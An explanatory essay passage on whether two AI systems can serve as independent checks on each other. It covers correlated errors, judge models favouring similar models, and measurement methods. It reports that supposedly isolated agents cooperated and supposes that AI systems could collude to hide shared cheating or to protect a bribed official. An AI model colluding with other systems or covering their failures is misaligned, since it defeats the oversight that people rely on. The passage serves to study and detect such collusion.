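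A system that reviews another's answers, instead of answering separately, may be too lenient if the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large model from the Chinese company Alibaba judged a smaller Alibaba model to be right 71% of the time and a model from Meta only 67%, although Meta's model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

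### Systems that cooperate

AI systems can make the same errors without any contact, but they need some coordination to collude. Systems whose errors on routine cases are unrelated can still collude on others, like the customs officers who split the proceeds of one large shipment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had cooperated.

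Those agents came from one developer. Their behavior shows that a ruler should not assume copies of a system will act separately just because somebody has tried to isolate them, but it leaves open whether models from different developers would cooperate. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are more likely to respond to a situation in the same way and to interpret each other's messages correctly. Models from different developers have less in common, but they can all read and write ordinary language, so there is no obvious technical barrier between them.

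Economic models of bribery apply only partly to AI systems. Two human inspectors collude because they both want the money. It is less clear what two AI systems would gain from colluding, though systems trained to score well on the same task might both benefit from hiding that they had cheated on it. People could also give the systems a common aim. For example, an official could bribe an engineer at each developer to make both systems protect him, and the systems would not need to communicate with each other.

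A ruler could test for coordination by giving the two systems the same cases twice, once with no possible contact and once with a channel between them. If they share more errors when they can communicate, the channel is responsible. One system could simply be copying the other's mistakes, but errors that consistently favour one person or hide the systems' own failures would be more suspicious. The test should include cases where both systems would gain by lying, because systems that process routine invoices honestly could still collude over something larger. The test would miss two systems that had been bribed separately, because they would not need the channel.

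### What partial independence is worth

The main reply to this evidence is that a check can be useful without being independent. In the 1,000-report example, a second system with a correlation of 0.6 still reduces the unseen errors from 50 to 31, and one with a correlation of 0.4 reduces them to about 21. Even the reduction at 0.6 may be worth the work of settling 38 disputes.

Experiments support this. Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three among their 48 programs. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting could not remove shared mistakes, so the worst groups still failed 419 times. A second source therefore protects a ruler well against one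 unusually bad source but poorly against an error that all the sources share.

For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures had been independent, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the instructions.

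How the ruler combines the answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, so a ruler who followed the majority would have done worse than one who relied on the best model alone. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a ruler who investigated every disagreement could in principle catch nearly every error, though with 15 models he would have to investigate very often.

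### How to measure it

To estimate the correlation between the systems' errors, a ruler needs cases whose answers he already knows, such as solved frauds or false entries he planted himself. The cases should be new or secret, because a system may have learned the answers to published ones during training.

He gives both systems the same cases and counts the errors and disagreements. For yes-or-no questions, if both systems are wrong with the same probability p and disagree on a share D of the cases, the measure that Goel and colleagues used reduces to the correlation:

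r = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

Suppose each system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and they disagree on 57. Then p is 0.05. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 95 cases, so r is 1 − 57/95, or 0.4. He should repeat the calculation for each kind of question, especially those where he has revealed an opinion or where powerful officials have something to hide.

When there are more than two possible answers, it also matters whether two models' wrong answers match, since different ones at least alert the ruler to a problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, and uses the other models in the test to estimate how much matching to expect anyway. This separates errors that most models make from a similarity peculiar to the pair. The distinction helps a ruler choose which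 two models to buy, but once he relies on them, either kind of shared error will mislead him.

Mistakes in the answer key can greatly inflate the estimated correlation between two systems' errors. If 2% of the "true" answers are wrong, two independent systems that each make errors 3% of the time will appear to have a correlation of about 0.37, because when both give the right answer to a question the key has wrong, both are marked wrong. The same faulty key adds only about 0.01 when each system misses a third of the questions, so the problem grows as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers to science questions, but listed flaws in the questions as one possible reason.

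A simpler test needs no estimate of each system's error rate. An inspector picks 100 of the day's matching answers at random and checks them by hand. In the 1,000-report example, he would find about three wrong answers on average if r was 0.6, and would have a 76% chance of finding none if the systems were independent. Repeating this daily for a week would distinguish the two cases fairly reliably. The inspector checks matching answers because only they can contain errors that both systems missed, though most officials would be tempted to have him check the disagreements instead.

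Chen proves that, with three or more systems, the correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the systems are wrong together. For example, three systems that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation in any pair, could all be wrong together in a quarter of cases or never. Chen also tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%, about two and a half times what their pairwise correlations suggested. That estimate rests on only 17 problems. A ruler can avoid relying on pairwise correlations by counting the cases that all his systems get wrong.

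Very rare failures are harder to measure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence when programs must almost never fail. Even if 1,000 test cases produce no shared error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, three errors a day would still get through in the example. No record of past cases will be long enough for a question that comes up once in a reign, such as whether a neighbour is about to invade.

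An outside observer can do some of this testing without the ruler's help. Kim and colleagues reused answers that public leaderboards had collected, and anyone can put new questions to models that are on sale. But the observer would be testing the public versions. A government may have retrained its copies, given them secret instructions or connected both to the same database, and any of these changes could make the two systems more alike than the public versions are.
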